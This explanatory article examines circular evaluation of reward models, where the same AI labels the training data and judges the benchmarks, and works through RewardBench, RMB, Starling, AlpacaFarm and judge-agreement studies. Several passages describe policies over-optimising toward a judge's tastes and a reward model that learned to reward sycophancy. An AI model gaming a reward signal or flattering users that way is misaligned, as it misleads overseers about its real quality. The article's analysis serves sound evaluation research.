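# Circular evaluation of reward models: AI-labelled training data scored by AI-judged benchmarks

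## How reward models are trained and scored, and where one AI does both

A reward model scores answers to prompts. For each prompt in its training data, a person or an AI has picked the better of two answers, and training pushes the model to score that answer higher. Developers then use the model's scores to train a language model, called the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although since 2023 the feedback has often come from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or a similar model. A reward model is AI-labelled if an AI picked the preferred answers in its training data, and human-labelled if people did.

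Testing a reward model also requires comparisons, and an AI is cheaper than people for this too. An AI judge is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or to grade a single answer. Circular evaluation means scoring a reward model against verdicts from the same AI that supplied its training labels, or from a related one. A high score may mean that people would like the answers the reward model rates highly, or only that it reproduces the judge's verdicts, and the score alone doesn't show which. Most of the direct evidence on how much this matters comes from models from 2023 and 2024.

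### Learning a score from chosen and rejected answers

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against the reward model.

The second step starts from triples: a prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. Developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token (word fragment) of the answer into one number, $r_\theta(x, y)$. Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable weights. To get from two such numbers to a prediction, they borrow a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability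 that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. If the strengths are exponentials of scores, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, that probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all the triples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin by which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ converts this margin into the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's choice. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a loss, which is near zero when the probability is high and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. At a margin of 0, the model scores both answers equally, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls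 to 0.13 at a margin of 2 and rises to 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the rejected answer scores higher. The slope is steepest for pairs that the model gets badly wrong, so those pairs change the weights most.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a single score has no meaning on its own. This applies, for example, to the lowest and highest scores, −33.5 and 2.7, that the best reward model trained in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) gave on one benchmark.

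The formula is also the same whoever made the choices. Suppose a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $P$. The margin that minimises the expected loss is then the labeller's log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. So in the ideal case, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, a reward model trained on GPT-4's choices becomes a fast numerical copy of GPT-4's preferences, including its mistakes. Real reward models fall short of this and are also influenced by the language model they start from, so how closely they match GPT-4 has to be measured.

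GPT-4's labels are attractive because it can produce so many. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew four answers to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 models, including GPT-4. They then had GPT-4 score the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yielded about 340,000 labelled pairs, which they used in training their reward model, UltraRM. Wang and colleagues paid three to five people to compare each pair of answers, dropped the pairs with too much disagreement, and finished with 7,118 pairs.

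### Training a policy with the score

In the third step the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Wang and colleagues got their best results with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Their policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and the reward of each answer counted relative to the average of the other three. They also charged the policy for drifting away from the model it started as, so that the quantity to maximise is roughly

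$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, KL a measure of how far apart their answers are in distribution, and $\beta$ the weight of the charge. The charge limits how far the policy can go in exploiting the reward model's errors. It does nothing about whose preferences the reward model learned. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the more common algorithm in early RLHF work, differs mainly in using an additional trained model to estimate what reward to expect.

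Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy writes n answers, and the reward model picks one. DPO (direct preference optimization) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The DPO policy still defines an implicit reward, which for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two answers to it. Benchmarks for reward models can therefore score DPO policies too. If GPT-4 chose between the answers in the training data, DPO trains the policy on GPT-4's preferences directly, without a reward model in between.

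### Where an AI judge can enter the evaluation

One place is the test of the reward model itself. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a gold label, the verdict that the benchmark counts as correct. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward model prefers the answer with the gold label:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{chosen}}) > r(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

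A reward model that chooses at random between two answers would score about 50%. If the gold labels came from GPT-4, a reward model that perfectly copied GPT-4's preferences would score 100%, even if people disagreed with those preferences.

The other place is the test of the policy that the reward model helped to train. Here the usual measure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a rival's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define it as

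$$\text{winrate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

where $z_m$ is the policy's answer to prompt $x$, $z_b$ is the answer of a fixed baseline model, and $f$ is the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$. The chain from labels to verdict is longer here. The labels shape the reward model, the reward model shapes the policy, and only then does the judge see anything. Each link can lose some of the judge's preferences, or amplify them.

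An AI-judged evaluation need not be circular. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to judge their policies on three benchmarks, but people chose all the preference labels behind the NVIDIA reward model, so it hadn't trained on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. On one of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard, the policy trained with REINFORCE rose from 55.7 to 85.0. GPT-4-Turbo did have some influence on the policies, because the team also used MT-Bench scores as a validation metric when choosing which checkpoint (saved version) of a policy to keep.

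### Whose verdicts the benchmarks contain

Five benchmarks turn up again and again in this literature. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard score policies, while RewardBench and RMB score reward models.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, the oldest of these benchmarks. It has 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 grades the answer to each turn out of 10, and a model's score is the mean of its 160 grades, not a win rate. GPT-4 graded maths poorly, passing a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Having it solve each problem first and then grade with its own solution as a reference cut the failures to 3 in 20, but also made GPT-4 the source of the answer key. Fifty-eight human labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about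 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from six models, but those votes were used to check GPT-4 and don't count towards any later model's score.

The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and usually called Arena. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for one of the answers before the site reveals which models they were. The site collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. The Bradley-Terry model turns the votes, all cast by people, into an Arena score for each model. The formula is the same as before, except that the items are now whole models and $r_i$ is the rating of model $i$.

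AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions typical of what users typed into a web demo. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and also compares them with the answers of the model under test. The original win rate was easy to inflate. The same model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to be detailed. Dubois and colleagues therefore fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, with terms for the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. After this correction, the same two prompts score 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction removes one known bias, but the win rate still depends on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences because the regression is fitted only to them.

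Arena-Hard (Arena-Hard-Auto) takes its prompts from people but uses AI models to filter them and judge the answers. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Arena users and sorted them into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo marked each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the team discarded prompts with fewer than six, then drew 500 from the rest. An older GPT-4 supplies the baseline answers. A judge such as GPT-4-Turbo or Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the baseline and the tested model's answer on a five-point scale, once in each order. To check the filtering, the team compared GPT-4-Turbo's marks on 200 prompts with a "ground truth" set by the majority vote of three other AI models, and found 85.6% agreement.

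Among reward-model benchmarks, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) relies most completely on AI for its gold labels. It collected real users' prompts in 49 scenarios, from helpful tasks to requests a model ought to refuse, and had 14 language models answer them. GPT-4-Turbo first wrote five key features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then scored each answer against them on a five-point scale. Two answers could form a pair if their scores differed by less than 2.5 points but were not equal, and the higher-scoring answer was labelled as the better one. The benchmark has over 18,000 of these pairs. It also has a best-of-N test, which a reward model passes only if it ranks the winning answer above every losing answer in a list.

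When three human annotators re-judged a sample of pairs, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with them on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that copied GPT-4-Turbo perfectly would therefore score 100% on RMB but agree with these annotators only about three times in four. People also disagree with one another, so no model could agree with all of them, but a model's score could still rise a lot without the model agreeing with people any more often.

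| Benchmark | What it scores | Who or what decides | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Policy, mean grade out of 10 | GPT-4 | The questions, and votes to check the judge |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Policy, win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing to the verdicts |
| Arena-Hard | Policy, win rate against GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-Turbo or Gemini-1.5-Pro | The original prompts |
| RMB | Reward model, pairwise and best-of-N accuracy | GPT-4-Turbo's scores | The prompts, and a check on a sample of pairs |
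| RewardBench | Reward model, pairwise accuracy | Varies by subset | Varies by subset |
| Arena | Policy, Arena score | Users' votes | All the verdicts |

### RewardBench, subset by subset

In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) assembled RewardBench from older datasets, so its gold labels have several different origins. The main part has 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A fifth section, Prior Sets, reuses the test sets of earlier preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others.

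| Subsets | Pairs | What decided the gold label | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy, Length, Hard (Chat) | 290 | The answer of the model with the higher AlpacaEval win rate | Every pair, for correctness |
| MT Bench Easy, Medium (Chat) and Hard (Chat Hard) | 105 | The higher GPT-4 grade | Every pair; about 10% of completions thrown out |
| LLMBar Natural, Neighbor, GPTInst, GPTOut, Manual (Chat Hard) | 419 | Researchers' own judgment | Every pair |
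| Refusals Dangerous, Offensive (Safety) | 200 | A rule: refusal beats harmful text | That the rejected text was harmful |
| XSTest Should Refuse, Should Respond (Safety) | 404 | A rule set by the type of prompt | Every pair, selected by hand |
| Do Not Answer (Safety) | 136 | A rule: harmless answer beats one flagged as harmful | Relied on the source dataset's flags |
| PRM Math (Reasoning) | 447 | Reference solution beats a wrong one | Relied on the source dataset |
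| HumanEvalPack, six programming languages (Reasoning) | 984 | Working code beats buggy code | Relied on the source dataset |
| Prior Sets | 17,200 | Human preferences | Labels are people's own |

The 105 MT Bench pairs are the ones where an AI picked the winner. Easy pairs match an answer GPT-4 graded 10 with one it graded 1. Medium pairs match a 9 with a 2 to 5, and Hard pairs match a 7 or 8 with a 5 or 6. People then read the pairs and removed the faulty ones. Lambert and colleagues note that the Hard pairs mostly came down to style, such as a short answer against a long one, and that they did not overrule a preference as long as there was some reason for it. This kind of human check removes factual errors but keeps GPT-4's preferences about style.

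An AI judge influenced the AlpacaEval pairs indirectly, by producing the win rates that ranked the models. In the Easy subset, the winning answers come from GPT-4 Turbo, which has a win rate of 97.7%, and the losing answers come from Alpaca 7B, a small early model with a win rate of 26.5%. GPT-4 did not judge the individual pairs, and people only confirmed the result for each one.

In two subsets of LLMBar, GPTInst and GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote the decoy instruction or the losing answer, but the researchers who built the benchmark decided which answer was right, according to their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Wang and colleagues list both subsets under "GPT-4 as Ground Truth", a classification that needs a small correction.

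GPT-4's grades decided 3.5% of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. Under the 2024 paper's scoring rule, those pairs carry about 6% of the final score, because Chat is a small section with the same weight as the large ones. The AlpacaEval pairs carry another 18%. Whether a RewardBench score is circular depends on which section it came from. Every Chat pair relies on an AI's verdict, either on the answer or on the model that wrote it, while no Reasoning pair does, because code can be judged by whether it works.

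### Starling, a complete circle

For the Starling models, GPT-4 both labelled the training data and acted as the benchmark judge. The labels are GPT-4's rankings of answers in Nectar, a dataset that Banghua Zhu and colleagues released in 2023.

The company Nexusflow trained a reward model on these rankings. According to its model card, Nexusflow's *Starling-RM-34B*, the developers replaced the last layer of the chat model Yi-34B-Chat with a linear layer that outputs a single score. They used a K-wise loss, which extends the Bradley-Terry idea from a pair of answers to a ranked list of K. A second card, Nexusflow's *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, describes using PPO and this reward model's scores to train a small open model, Openchat-3.5-0106, into the policy Starling-LM-7B-beta. The headline result on that card is 8.12 on MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4, which had also ranked the answers used to train the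 reward model.

An earlier version was also trained on GPT-4's preferences and scored by GPT-4. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, reports a score of 8.09 on MT-Bench, above every model of the day except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 had scored 7.94 in the original MT-Bench paper. The result may reflect remarkable ability for a policy with 7 billion parameters, training that fitted the policy to its judge's preferences, or some of both. The developers openly treat GPT-4's preferences as the experiment's "gold reward model" in a passage reproduced in *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, an article on the news site The Decoder. The article gives adding human feedback data as a possible next step.

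The increase from 8.09 to 8.12 deserves less attention than it gets in the cards. The two policies started from different versions of Openchat, and chance could easily produce a gap of 0.03, since Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench could separate only 22.6% of pairs among 20 leading models with confidence.

Starling's reward model was also trained and scored on labels from the same family of AI models. On RMB, where GPT-4-Turbo supplied the gold labels, Starling-RM-34B had the highest overall score of the discriminative reward models, which output a number, unlike chat models prompted to act as judges. This overlap makes a score hard to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee a high one. In the detailed results of Zhou and colleagues, Starling's lead came from the harmlessness half. On pairwise helpfulness it scored 77.4%, behind several other reward models, and the best score, 83.8%, went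 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

### The judges after GPT-4

These examples use GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, which dates them to 2023 and 2024. However, the judge in a benchmark that scores policies can be replaced, and users began doing so early on. MT-Bench began with GPT-4 as its judge, and by October 2024 Wang and colleagues were running it with GPT-4-Turbo. Li and colleagues name a Google model as an alternative judge for Arena-Hard. The MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard papers show which judges were in use when they were published, but not which are used in 2026. A 2026 score is therefore hard to interpret, and can't be compared with an older one, unless the judge's name and version are reported with it. The use of AI judges is itself well established. In the November 2026 edition, Lambert covers prompted AI judges under reward models, as "generative reward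 modeling", and has sections on balancing AI with human feedback and on building language models specifically for judging.

RMB and RewardBench store their verdicts in the data. Anyone who runs the published RMB in 2026 still scores reward models against verdicts from the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, and the MT Bench pairs in the original RewardBench still carry GPT-4's grades. These verdicts are dated, but they don't make the evaluation circular for a reward model trained on labels from an unrelated newer AI. A policy benchmark with an up-to-date judge avoids dated verdicts, but it becomes circular again as soon as developers take their training labels from the judge model.

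## The case for AI judges as stand-ins for people

The Starling developers openly used GPT-4 both to label training data and to judge the benchmark, and there is a serious argument that this does little harm. People are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another. If an AI judge agrees with a person about as often as a second person would, its verdict is roughly as useful as the second person's. A reward model trained on the judge's labels has then learned roughly what people like, and a score from the same judge is a cheap estimate of the score people would give.

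Zheng and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI judges could stand in for people, because human evaluation is "exceptionally slow and costly". They argued that the older automatic methods were no substitute. Some of these count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, which makes little sense for open-ended questions. Others are exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which barely distinguished chat models from the base models they were built from. They also had reason to expect AI judges to agree with people, because models like GPT-4 had often been trained with RLHF and so had already learned from human preferences.

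AI judges cost much less than people. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $300 per 1,000 comparisons, while their AI judges cost $12. Labelling 10,000 training pairs by hand cost $3,000 once, and evaluating each model with people cost another $242. A team comparing dozens of checkpoints and settings would pay that $242 dozens of times.

Another argument is consistency. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites both consistency and cost as reasons for relying mainly on GPT-4. AlpacaFarm measured consistency by comparing single annotations with the majority of three others. The average error was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4 is less consistent when the answers are similar, though. When Zheng and colleagues showed it pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, and then swapped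 their order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.

### How often the judges agree with people

The models in the MT-Bench study ranged from the raw LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Each labeller compared answers to at least 20 questions. Agreement means the probability that a random GPT-4 verdict and a random person's vote match on a random question. The study ran the same comparison on about 3,000 Arena votes.

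| Votes | GPT-4 with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question, ties dropped | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, first question, ties kept | 66% | 63% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up, ties dropped | 85% | 82% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up, ties kept | 66% | 67% |
| Arena, ties dropped | 87% | – |
| Arena, ties kept | 64% | – |

The usually quoted figure of 85% excludes every comparison in which GPT-4 or the person declared a tie, or in which GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped. On the first question, that leaves 859 of 1,343 comparisons, so the figure covers only the 64% in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a clear winner. Random guessing would give 50% agreement with ties excluded and 33% with ties included.

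GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it usually picks the answer most people prefer. If a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular answer on every pair, two random people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person with probability $p$. If two people agree 81% of the time, $p$ is about 0.89, so this ideal judge would reach 89%. If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ideal judge reaches only 81%. GPT-4's 85% lies between these two limits, which is about as well as any judge could be expected to do on these answers.

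Some of the remaining disagreement may also be human error. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, the team showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning. Labellers found it reasonable in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote.

AlpacaFarm reports much lower agreement rates, but its judge also agrees with people about as often as another person does. The judge is a pool of 13 simulated annotators, each a different combination of an OpenAI model and a prompt. The pool matched the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and another crowdworker matched that majority on 66%. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. The team hired 34 crowdworkers and kept only the 16 who agreed with the authors' own choices more than 70% of the time.

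The highest agreement rates come from the *Secrets of RLHF* study. Its human evaluators compared answers to 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, without knowing which model had written which answer. GPT-4 agreed with them 91% of the time, and they agreed with each other 93% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many pairs or evaluators these rates are based on.

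The three studies' results differ so much partly because the answers being compared are closer in quality in some studies than in others. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. An agreement rate therefore means little without the rate at which people agree with each other on the same pairs. Developers also tend to care about close comparisons, such as one training method against a slightly different one, where the judge agrees with people least.

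### Agreement on whole rankings

Someone choosing between models needs the right order more than the right verdict on each pair, and random errors average out over hundreds of questions. The usual standard for the order is Arena. *Replacing Judges with Juries*, for instance, treats Arena votes as the ground truth when it compares AI judges on Arena-Hard prompts (*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024)). The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

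$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared several benchmarks with Arena scores, in a table labelled as covering nine models. Arena-Hard reached 85.7%, MT-Bench 82.9% and length-controlled AlpacaEval 82.1%. The paper's own system, in which AI models write the questions, debate each other and sit on a jury, reached 91.7%. Tests with fixed answer keys did far worse, with MMLU at 56.4% and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 36.8%. For a team that can't afford human votes, this is a good reason to prefer an AI judge to a fixed-answer test.

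Nine models are too few to support a much stronger conclusion than that. A standard approximation gives a correlation of 0.86 a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.97. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers $\rho$ by 1/60, so fewer than two such swaps separate Arena-Hard from MT-Bench. Without ties, $\rho$ for nine models must be a multiple of 1/60. Of the four AI-judged results, only Auto-Arena's 91.7% fits, so the other three probably come from a different number of models.

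The nine models also came from eight different companies and varied widely in quality. A developer can't infer from a high correlation across such a group that the judge can rank five variants of one model.

Dubois and colleagues ran a check much closer to that problem. They applied several training methods, including PPO and best-of-n, to a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. They did this once with simulated annotators both supplying the preference labels and judging the results, and once with crowdworkers doing both. Each time, they measured the win rate against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

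The two pipelines ranked the systems almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. That figure includes models the team didn't train, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 7B itself, which are easy to place at the top and bottom. Without them the correlation is 0.94, equivalent to one swap of neighbours among six systems. Among the training methods the team ran in both pipelines, PPO came first and best-of-n second each time. DPO tied with PPO in the AI pipeline, but the team reports no human result for it.

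This is the best evidence for defenders of AI judges, because the AI pipeline was fully circular and still ranked the methods much as the human one did. In the human pipeline, though, the team retrained every method on human labels before people judged it. The result supports using AI labels and AI judges to choose a *method*, but it doesn't show whether people would like the policies the AI pipeline produced.

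### Two checks from 2026

AI judges have changed since 2023, and some recent papers test their own judge before relying on it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of preference model and reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates judged by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One person re-judged 500 pairs of answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 442 of them, or 88.4%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77. With only one annotator, there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare this with.

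The team also scored three methods with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, although the top method's win rate varied from 36.1% to 46.1% depending on the judge. The gaps between the best and worst methods were small, from 0.9 to 3.1 points. In the human check, GPT-4o-mini gave one side 279 wins and the person gave it 273, a difference of 1.2 points, which is about as large as some of those gaps. This difference wouldn't affect the ranking if it were the same for every method, but the paper doesn't report agreement by method. The judges also all come from OpenAI, so comparing them can't reveal a bias they share.

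The other check found much higher agreement, but its result applies more narrowly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular user. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters and the AI judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then scored both answers. The raters and the judge preferred the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs.

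These pairs were designed to be easy to tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the suitable answers an average of 0.97 and the unsuitable ones 0.12. The team then used the judge for a harder job, scoring answers from a very small policy that six reward models had steered in turn, by best-of-n and by PPO. The judge's averages ran from 0.08 to 0.33, all below the 0.39 it had given the deliberately unsuitable answers. The human check shows that the judge can tell a suitable answer from an unsuitable one, but Ma and colleagues have no human ratings to test whether it can rank policies that mostly give unsuitable answers.

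### When the policy has trained toward the judge

Except for AlpacaFarm, none of these checks covers a policy trained on labels from the same judge that scores it. Zheng and colleagues came close in a small experiment, in which fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench grade from 2.74 to 5.95 but its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style "preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". How much the higher grade means depends on whether GPT-4's preferences do approximate human ones.

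To see why, write the judge's score for an answer as $J = H + e$. Here $H$ is how much people like the answer and $e$ is the judge's own taste, the part that people don't share. An agreement study shows that $e$ is small compared with $H$ across answers from ordinary models. If a policy then trains to raise $J$, the gain that the judge reports is

$$\Delta J = \Delta H + \Delta e$$

Training raises whichever of the two terms is easier to raise, so $\Delta e$ tends to be positive when the labels come from the judge. When the labels come from people, training shouldn't systematically push $e$ up or down unless people and the judge make the same mistakes.

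A high average can hide this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge scores numbered lists higher than people do. It agrees with people on 90% of pairs in which both answers or neither has a list, but on only 40% of pairs in which just one does. If those mixed pairs make up a tenth of the total, overall agreement is 85%. A policy trained on this judge's labels learns to write lists every time. When its answers are compared with those of a baseline that writes plain paragraphs, every pair is mixed, and agreement is 40%.

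How much this matters depends on how strongly training optimises the reward. The mildest case is best-of-n, where the reward model only picks among answers that the policy would have written anyway. If $H$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, and the reward model copies the judge perfectly, an agreement rate of 85% implies a correlation of $\sin(0.35\pi) \approx 0.89$ between $J$ and $H$. The real share of the gain is the square of that, 79%, so the judge's score overstates the improvement by about a quarter, which a defender of AI judges could accept. At AlpacaFarm's 65% agreement, the real share would be only 21%, although this is too pessimistic because some of the disagreement is noise in the human votes. PPO can also move the policy far from the answers on which agreement was measured, and the calculation then no longer applies.

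*Secrets of RLHF* gives an example in which using an AI judge was harmless. It trained policies over several rounds of PPO, and both GPT-4 and people compared each round with the starting model. On helpfulness, the four rounds had win rates of 39%, 62%, 73% and 67% according to GPT-4, and 44%, 65%, 69% and 65% according to people. GPT-4 and people picked the same best round on all three of the study's tasks, and both found that performance declined afterwards. GPT-4's judgments can therefore match people's preferences even after reinforcement learning has changed the policy substantially. But the reward models were trained on human labels, so the training did not specifically push the policies toward GPT-4's preferences.

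AlpacaFarm includes the harmful case. Besides retraining its methods on human labels, the team showed people answers from PPO policies trained on AI labels.

| Policy | Win rate, simulated judge | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44% |
| PPO on the simulated annotators' labels | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt | – | 50% |
| PPO on human labels | – | 55% |

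The simulated judge, which had also supplied the training labels, rated the model ten points higher after PPO on those labels, but people saw no improvement. A difference in taste could explain the gap, but so could label noise. The team had flipped 25% of the simulated training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency, and noisy labels make a worse reward model.

A second result concerns over-optimisation, the point at which a policy keeps earning more reward while its answers get worse. With human labels and human judges, win rates rose and then fell as training went on, and the noisy pool of simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. When a single GPT-4 prompt both labelled and judged, win rates never fell, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Dubois and colleagues suspect that win rates fell under human labels partly because the annotators'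 inconsistency made the reward model worse. If so, GPT-4's consistency, which makes it attractive as a judge, also helped to remove the drop in win rates that would have shown training had gone too far.

Defenders can fairly reply that AlpacaFarm's simulated score was meant to help developers choose a method cheaply before retraining it on human labels, not to estimate how much people would like the simulated policy. The ranking of methods was reliable for that choice. For deploying a policy trained on AI labels, AlpacaFarm recommends labelling with the single GPT-4 prompt without added noise. A policy trained on those labels won 50% of comparisons judged by people, six points more than the starting model, while training on human labels gained eleven points. GPT-4's judgments evidently overlap a good deal with people's. Human judges also have tastes of their own, since the crowdworkers, like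 the simulated annotators, preferred longer answers.

The reply works best when the methods being compared optimise equally hard for the judge's taste, because $\Delta e$ then cancels out. A method that is better at optimising will tend to raise $e$ more and also to rank first, as best-of-1024 did under the single GPT-4 prompt. Experiments that vary the source of the labels can test whether preference leakage (a judge's bias toward models trained on its own or a related model's data) is large enough to change rankings. AlpacaFarm also assumes a judge much more powerful than the policy, and acknowledges that this assumption fails for anyone building a state-of-the-art model.

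The cost argument for AI judges still holds early in a project, when a team may want to discard most of its candidates quickly. But these points make it hard to justify leaving people out at the end. At AlpacaFarm's prices, it costs $242 to have people judge the one policy that a team means to report.

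## The case that shared AI labels inflate scores

In AlpacaFarm, training on the simulated judge's labels raised a policy's win rate by ten points according to that judge, but people saw no improvement. The judge's labels affect the score more directly when the reward model itself is being tested, because the model learns to predict those labels and an AI-judged benchmark then checks its predictions against more labels from the same judge.

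Each AI label reflects both what people prefer and the judge's errors, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not distinguish between them. If GPT-4 tends to pick the answer with more headings, a reward model can lower its loss by giving such answers higher scores. This lowers its accuracy on pairs that people labelled but raises it on pairs that GPT-4 labelled.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a case where such a habit was visible in a reward model's weights. The model adds up weighted scores for named behaviours, so anyone can read off what it learned. It was fitted to the choices of Gemma, a Google model that was following Anthropic's written constitution for its Claude models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so sycophantic answers earned a higher score. An ordinary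 reward model could learn the same tendency without any single weight that shows it.

Researchers who study search engines have also described this problem. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists "circularity" first among evaluation flaws and warns that a system trained and scored with signals from the same AI evaluator can score higher without serving its users better.

### A worked example

Suppose people have a clear preference on every pair of answers, so each label is either right or wrong by their standard. An AI judge matches people on 80% of pairs. One reward model trains on the judge's labels and matches the judge on 90% of new pairs. Another trains on human labels and matches people on 78%. Suppose the errors are independent, meaning that each reward model makes its mistakes equally often whether the judge is right or wrong.

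With only two answers to choose from, two parties who both disagree with people must agree with each other. The AI-labelled model therefore matches people when it copies a correct verdict or departs from a wrong one:

$$0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.74$$

The human-labelled model matches the judge when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.78 \times 0.80 + 0.22 \times 0.20 = 0.668$$

| Reward model | Score on the AI-judged benchmark | Score on a human-judged benchmark |
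|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled | 90% | 74% |
| Human-labelled | 66.8% | 78% |

The human-labelled model scores 4 points higher than the AI-labelled model on the human-judged benchmark but 23 points lower on the AI-judged one. Even a reward model that agreed with people on every pair would score only 80% on the AI-judged benchmark, ten points below the AI-labelled model.

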